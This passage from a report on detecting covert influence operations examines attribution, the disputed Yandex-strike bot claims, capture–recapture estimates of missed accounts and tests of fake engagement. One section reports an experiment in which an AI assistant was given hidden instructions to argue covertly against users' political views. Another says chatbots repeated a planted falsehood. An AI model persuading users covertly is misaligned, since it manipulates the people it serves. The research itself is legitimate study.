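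Few published reports state how confident they are in their attributions. Of the 59 that Pamment and Smith reviewed, eight expressed high confidence, two medium and none low. The rest either made no attribution or presented one as fact without stating a confidence level, sometimes after admitting that they couldn't verify it.

A single confidence rating can also hide large differences between claims. Investigators may be highly confident that one team controls twenty accounts, fairly confident that it works in Russia, and unsure whether any official ordered the campaign. The label "Kremlin-backed" does not distinguish between these claims. Pamment and Smith note that the Russian government did not own the Internet Research Agency, though the agency probably acted on the government's behalf or instructions.

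Politics can also affect how investigators word an attribution. The EU's diplomatic service reportedly softened a 2020 report on COVID-19 disinformation after pressure from Beijing. A cautious attribution may therefore reflect weak evidence or a reluctance to offend, and readers can't tell which unless investigators explain.

### Did drone strikes silence Russian bots?

In October 2026, a claim about Russian-run accounts spread before researchers could check it. Ukrainian drones struck three data centres belonging to the Russian technology company Yandex between 7 and 11 October. Posts on X soon claimed that Russian-run accounts had stopped posting among supporters of the German party AfD, Donald Trump's MAGA movement and the British party Reform UK. Six of the most widely shared posts drew 6.3 million views. Ukraine's president repeated the claim at a security conference on 12 October (Allnutt,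 2026, *Zelenskyy Says Yandex Strikes Crippled Pro-Kremlin Bots But Tech Experts Question Evidence*).

Graphika's *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations* traced the most cited evidence to a chart from the internet company Cloudflare. The chart showed automated traffic from Yandex's network falling to 0.4% of its recent peak, but that traffic came mostly from the crawler that reads web pages for Yandex's search engine. The chart contained no data on social media accounts or on Reform UK, although one popular version put the party's logo beside it.

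Graphika then counted posts in the communities themselves. On Sunday 11 October, 1,022 accounts in AfD-related communities published 40,365 posts, 4% fewer than the 42,040 published by 1,037 accounts a week earlier. In the previous 11 weeks, the Sunday total had risen or fallen by as much as 38%. A chart shared by a Czech member of the European Parliament had shown activity around the AfD falling by 56%, but it had no platform or source listed. Graphika found the clearest declines in Russian-speaking communities.

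Holnburger (2026), in *Sand im Getriebe der Desinfomaschine*, also found the viral charts misleading, though he thought the strikes might still have consequences. Similarly, Vivdych (2026), in *Russia-linked bot networks kept their weekly rhythm after drone strikes*, reports that the monitoring company LetsData saw no break in the activity of the networks it follows.

Graphika's count is strong evidence against a collapse, but it couldn't have detected the loss of a slow campaign. Twenty personas that each posted once a week would publish about three posts on an average Sunday. Losing those posts would barely change a total of 42,000, so the count doesn't rule out Russian-run accounts.

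The silence of the supposed Scottish independence supporters during Iran's internet shutdowns was better evidence, because observers were watching specific accounts and a nationwide shutdown could plausibly have cut off the people running them. In the Yandex case, people started with an outage and looked for any graph that fell, without first identifying any Russian-run accounts.

### The cost of a wrongful accusation

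The Yandex claims implied that many real AfD, MAGA and Reform UK supporters were Russian bots. People given that label can lose an account or an audience, and can't easily disprove it. The label can also give opponents an excuse to ignore a whole movement's arguments. An investigation might even reveal a pseudonymous exile's name to the government they fled.

The burden is also uneven, as the false alarms in the TeleTwin tests showed. Real people can join something that operators started. In 2018, Facebook removed a group that an adversary had created to promote a demonstration, but hundreds of real people had signed up by then.

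Investigators can guard against false accusations by requiring evidence of deception for each account. If 95 of the 100 accounts in a group are fake, an announcement that calls all of them fake accuses five innocent people. Investigators can describe accounts with weaker evidence as amplifiers, whose owners may be sincere.

A second team can also check the evidence before anyone acts. DiResta's election partnership checked the tips it received from the US government, and the platforms then ignored some of the material it sent them. Such checks work only if the reviewers are free to disagree. Pamment and Smith warn that researchers who depend on platforms for early access are unlikely to contradict those platforms. They want companies and governments to publish their methods, criteria and confidence levels even when the underlying records must stay private.

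Investigators can also describe a campaign without naming its sponsor. Researchers who found coordinated link sharing in support of the AfD couldn't verify who was behind it, according to the Weizenbaum Institute. Platforms could still use the finding to identify which links to examine, without guessing whether the party, a foreign government or a group of enthusiasts had organised the sharing.

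## How much goes unnoticed, and how much does it matter?

A takedown report can't show how many campaigns a platform missed, because it lists only those the platform caught. Collecting more reports helps less if every team looks for similar signs, because campaigns without those signs will be missing from every report.

Research based on the reports has the same gap. Milzner, Thiele and Gong (2025), in *Just the tip of the iceberg?*, reviewed 83 studies of campaigns that researchers had observed online. The studies focused on elections, state-backed operators and text on Twitter/X, with less attention to video, images and forms of manipulation specific to other platforms. Gong told the Weizenbaum Institute that most studies identifying campaigns rely on data released by Twitter. Most of this evidence would not cover a slow campaign about a local bridge toll, run on Facebook between elections.

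### What detectors learn from caught campaigns

Suppose covert campaigns run 1,000 accounts on a platform, 600 of them noisy and 400 quiet. The platform catches 80% of the noisy accounts and 5% of the quiet ones, then publishes a list of the 500 it caught. Quiet accounts are 40% of the total but 4% of the list.

A researcher then tests a new detector on the list. If it has the same strengths as the platform's own, it finds 384 of the 480 noisy accounts and one of the 20 quiet ones, for a recall of 77%. Its recall on all 1,000 accounts would be 50%, but nobody can calculate that without knowing which 500 accounts the platform missed. Training a detector on the list would make the problem worse. The list has 24 noisy accounts for every quiet one, so the detector would mostly learn to find more noisy accounts.

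Trends in takedowns can mislead too. If the operators changed tactics the next year, so that 300 accounts were noisy and 700 quiet, the platform would catch only 275. Its published total would fall by almost half even though the number of campaign accounts hadn't changed. The total could also fall if the platform dismissed investigators, so a drop isn't good evidence that there are fewer campaigns.

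### Estimating the total from two searches

Two independent investigations can give a rough idea of what both missed. Suppose one team finds 40 accounts in a campaign, another finds 30, and 12 accounts are on both lists. The first team found 12 of the second team's 30 accounts, or 40%. If it also found 40% of the whole campaign, the campaign has 40 ÷ 0.4 = 100 accounts. In general:

estimated total = first team's accounts × second team's accounts ÷ accounts both found

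Together the teams found 58 different accounts out of an estimated 100, so about 42 remain undetected. The estimate uses capture–recapture, a method ecologists use to estimate how many fish are in a lake. Because both teams found only 12 of the same accounts, chance alone means the total could be anywhere from roughly 65 to 130.

The estimate is too low if the teams shared leads. Suppose a campaign has 200 accounts, and the teams independently find 40 and 30, with six in common. The formula correctly gives 200. If the first team then tells the second about six accounts the second had missed, the second team's list grows to 36 and the overlap to 12, so the estimate falls to 120. OpenAI and Meta regularly share leads, which helps them catch campaigns but makes this calculation unreliable.

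Quiet accounts cause a similar error even when the teams never communicate. If a campaign has 500 noisy accounts and 500 quiet ones, and each team finds 60% of the noisy accounts and 4% of the quiet ones, each team will find about 320 accounts, with about 181 in common. The estimate is then about 570, little more than the number of noisy accounts. For slow campaigns, it is better to treat the estimate as a minimum.

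False accusations instead inflate the estimate. If ten of the first team's 40 accounts and six of the second team's 30 belonged to innocent people, and none of those were on both lists, the real total would be about 30 × 24 ÷ 12 = 60, not 100. Two teams that search different languages or topics will also overestimate the total, because their lists will overlap too little.

Outsiders can seldom try this, because it requires lists of accounts, which companies often withhold.

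### Planting accounts and buying likes

A platform could measure its miss rate more directly by having a separate team run test personas without telling the staff who look for campaigns. If the staff found six of 20 personas, recall would be 30%, although with so few personas the true figure could be from about 12% to 54%. The personas would also need a year or more of history to resemble a slow campaign, and the result would apply only to campaigns like the one the team had designed.

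The Zurich experiment, in which Reddit removed 21 of 34 accounts, was an unauthorised version of such a test. The TeleTwin researchers avoided deceiving anyone by keeping their artificial campaigns off Telegram, so they could test only detectors that use public data, not Telegram's own defences.

Researchers can also buy fake engagement and measure how much of it the platforms remove. NATO StratCom COE has done this repeatedly since 2019. In that year's test, four in five of the fake likes, comments and other interactions it bought were still online after four weeks. For the latest edition, *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*, Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts (2026) opened 28 accounts on seven platforms, published 126 non-political posts and paid €252 for engagement with them. They identified 30,011 fake accounts that delivered the engagement.

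| Platform | Fake accounts removed after five weeks | Fake engagement still online after four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| VKontakte | 96% | 70% |
| X | 82% | 43% |
| YouTube | 55% | 56% |
| Bluesky | 55% | 100% |
| Facebook | 39% | 79% |
| Instagram | 22% | 84% |
| TikTok | 4% | 68% or 83% |

The researchers give two different figures for TikTok's remaining engagement. Removing an account doesn't necessarily remove its likes and comments. On average, the seven platforms removed 50.4% of the accounts, up from 13% in 2024. Without VKontakte, a Russian platform, the average would be 43%.

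We can't conclude from these 30,011 accounts that platforms miss at least half of all covert accounts, or an even larger share of the quiet ones. The accounts had already passed the checks at registration and delivered what their sellers promised, so the sample excludes accounts that the platforms had blocked earlier. The posts were also non-political. A team that investigates influence operations might never look at someone buying likes for a holiday photograph, and might look much harder at a political network of the same size.

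The test does show that leads help platforms remove fake activity. TikTok removed it from the posts the researchers pointed out, but not from the others. Ordinary user reports worked less well. Five days after the researchers reported a sample of the fake accounts, no platform had removed more than a quarter of them.

Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues also warn that fake accounts using AI-generated text are harder to detect when operators divide the activity into small, scattered actions. The purchases didn't test this because sellers deliver likes in bulk within days, so the experiment measures defences against an activity that slow campaigns can avoid.

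### Six steps from one group to a policy

Even a good count of hidden accounts wouldn't show whether they had changed anything. Investigators usually describe a campaign's spread with the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo published through the Brookings Institution in 2020. According to *The Breakout Scale*, he designed it for researchers who have to compare operations quickly from observable evidence, without reliable information about what the operators want. The table applies it to an imaginary campaign against a bridge toll.

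| Category | How far the operation has spread | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform | The posts stay in one Facebook group |
| 2 | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one platform | Members of other Facebook groups share them |
| 3 | Several communities on several platforms | People also share them on X and Reddit |
| 4 | Mainstream media amplify it | A regional newspaper repeats a claim |
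| 5 | Celebrities, candidates or other prominent people amplify it | A candidate for mayor repeats the claim |
| 6 | It triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or includes a call for violence | The council suspends the toll |

A higher category doesn't necessarily mean a larger audience. OpenAI put its "Trolling Stone" case, the campaign defending Konstantin Rudnev, at the low end of Category 4 because regional news outlets in Argentina had published some of its articles, although the campaign's Facebook posts typically drew fewer than ten reactions. The "Fish Food" operation supplied text to accounts with tens of thousands of followers but reached only the top of Category 3 because OpenAI saw no mainstream outlet amplify it.

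The scale also doesn't measure whether anyone changed their mind or acted differently. SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations* (2026) argues that the only rigorous measure of influence is a change in behaviour, compared with what would probably have happened without the campaign. By that standard, views and shares matter only if they help to estimate such a change. The standard is sound but hard to meet. After a council votes on a toll, for example, nobody can rerun the vote without the personas to see whether the result would change.

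### Fifty-seven views or 150,000

"Fish Food" provides a rare comparison of similar posts from different accounts. A ChatGPT user with ties to Rybar, a Russian network with about 1.4 million subscribers on its main Telegram channel, generated seven tweets with one prompt. OpenAI found six of them on X, each from a different account. Their views ranged from 57, for an account with 827 followers, to more than 150,000, for an account with over 600,000 followers.

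The most-viewed of the six tweets had about 2,600 times as many views as the least-viewed, and its account had about 725 times as many followers. It therefore got less than four times as many views per follower, a difference that the wording, the timing or X's recommendations could explain. OpenAI concludes that follower counts probably mattered more than the use of AI. Six tweets are a small sample, but the conclusion is plausible because one model wrote them all in the same batch.

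If that is right, better text won't do much for a persona with few followers. A quiet campaign has to reach other people's audiences, for example by replying under popular posts or placing articles in established outlets. "Fish Food" wasn't a slow campaign, and the number of views doesn't show how many viewers already agreed with the tweets.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

The most relevant experiment on quiet persuasion used a chatbot instead of personas. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built an AI assistant and paid registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly assigned 3,160 participants to groups.

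For the next eight weeks, 1,422 of them used an assistant with hidden instructions about universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone. Whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation, the assistant argued briefly against the user's existing view. The other 1,738 used the same assistant without those instructions. At the end, 632 of the second group had one conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds about basic income.

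The eight weeks of covert arguments moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by 1 percentage point in the intended direction, compared with 21 points for the single open conversation. The 95% confidence interval for the covert effect ran from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so the effect on this question could have been zero. On a more sensitive scale that combined three questions, the covert effect was just large enough to distinguish from zero and about a tenth the size of the open conversation's.

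One reason was that the assistant had few openings to raise basic income. It did so in only about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered the subject. This was despite the researchers adding economic news and suggested topics to the platform partway through, because exposure was lower than expected.

The rarity of the arguments only partly explains the weak effect. The estimated effect on people who did receive an argument was still only about a fifth of the open conversation's, and people whose earlier chats had offered more openings were no more persuaded. Covert conversations had a median of 54 words in sentences about basic income, compared with 212 in open ones.

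Timing gave the open conversation some advantage, since the researchers measured its effect immediately, while some covert arguments were weeks old by the final survey. Among people who had an opening in the previous 24 hours, the covert effect was about three times as large as in the whole group, but still under a third of the open conversation's. Because the covert effect was so small, the researchers cancelled a survey planned for four weeks later, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the 21-point change lasted.

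### From a chatbot to a public thread

The chatbot had to wait for its user to mention money or work, but an operator can choose threads where people are already discussing the toll, so a lack of openings is a much smaller obstacle for personas. Unlike the chatbot, which was a single voice that everyone knew was a machine, personas can also pose as neighbours with relevant experience, and twenty of them can look like twenty people who independently agree.

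In other respects the chatbot had the advantage, since it had its user's attention in a private conversation, while many people scroll past a comment in a thread. Velez and colleagues also chose an issue on which they expected opinions to move easily, and think the effect would be smaller on a more polarised one. But the participants knew they were in a study and might see persuasive material, which may have made them more resistant.

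The result about brief mentions probably applies best to slow campaigns. A persona's weekly remark is about as long as the chatbot's asides, which had little effect even on people who received them. The experiment is much less informative about a persona that replies at length to one person, which is closer to the open conversation. The Zurich personas replied this way, but the researchers promised not to publish the results.

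The number of people reached also matters. If a company moved ten million chatbot users by 1 percentage point, 100,000 people would change sides. Only 100 people would change sides if twenty personas had the same effect on 10,000 readers. Velez and colleagues note that small effects could still decide a close election, but the election would have to be extremely close for a quiet campaign to decide it.

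### The case for not worrying much

Most of the campaigns in takedown reports reached almost nobody. PeaceData had few followers, most tweets in the last datasets Twitter shared had no likes, and the most-viewed meme that OpenAI found on Pixiv from the campaign against Sanae Takaichi had 108 views. OpenAI thinks "Trolling Stone" was designed more to create the appearance of engagement, which is perhaps the easiest thing to show a client, than to achieve it. Velez and colleagues' results suggest that passing remarks wouldn't have persuaded even a larger audience much.

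Undetected campaigns could be more effective than these, but they are probably smaller on average, because a larger audience means more people who might notice something wrong and report it. Searching for them also does harm, because false alarms affect genuine users and exaggerated alarms can spread further than the campaigns do, as the claims about the Yandex strikes did.

This argument is strongest for personas that post on social media and weaker for articles, because readers of articles see the outlet's name and have little reason to report the author. The invented journalists in the "Bogus Bylines" case, for example, published for more than a year.

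### Harm that opinion surveys miss

People who worry more about quiet campaigns reply that changing opinions is only one possible aim. The Weizenbaum Institute points out that campaigns often target beliefs about what other people believe. Suppose 80 genuine people comment on the toll and split evenly, 40 on each side. Adding 20 personas who oppose it would make the thread 60–40 against. A survey would find no change in opinion, but some supporters might stop speaking up, and a councillor who reads the thread might conclude that the toll was unpopular.

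No experiment described here measured that effect, so its size is unknown. Producing it also makes the operator easier to detect, because the personas have to appear in the same thread, and a slow campaign otherwise avoids that kind of shared activity. Spreading them over twenty threads would hide them better but add only one voice to each.

A campaign can also change what people discuss, which Jackson and Hendrix (2026) describe as the usual aim of Russian operations now. Their *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* introduces an interview with Patrick Warren and Darren Linvill of Clemson University. Warren, Linvill and their colleagues tracked fabricated stories about Volodymyr Zelenskyy, spread by a Russian campaign called Storm-1516, through social media and into Google searches. People who search for a rumour don't necessarily believe it, and a survey of opinions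 about Ukraine might not detect any change, but the campaign has taken up some of their attention.

Planted material may also reach people through AI tools. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate, of misconduct. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, the video was linked to Russia, and AI tools from Google and Microsoft repeated its falsehoods. If a chatbot repeats a planted claim, the claim's audience no longer depends on how many followers the original account has. Velez and colleagues tested only hidden instructions and acknowledge that feeding a chatbot biased sources could have larger effects. The Texas case shows that planted claims can get into chatbot answers, but not how many voters saw or believed those answers.

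*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* proposes measuring some of these effects directly. Its framework covers conversations between individuals and AI systems, how far personas have become part of a community, and information already inside the models. This approach would suit patient personas better than counting platforms does, but researchers would need access to private conversations and model behaviour to use much of it.

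Harassment can work with almost no audience. The Chinese ChatGPT user whose reports OpenAI read described a campaign that spread a fake obituary and photographs of a gravestone for Jie Lijian, a living dissident. Voice of America's Chinese service reported such posts circulating in 2023. The user also claimed that operators provoked another critic, Hui Bo, into arguing with them, then filed thousands of complaints about his replies. X was restricting Hui's account in November 2025, though OpenAI couldn't confirm that the complaints were the reason.

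A survey of 1,000 people would almost certainly not include Jie or Hui, and view counts would make the campaigns against them look trivial. Detecting harassment also differs from detecting covert persuasion, because the target sees the hostile posts together. A platform-wide search may miss ten accounts that each post once a month, but a person who receives all ten messages can report them and give investigators their first lead.
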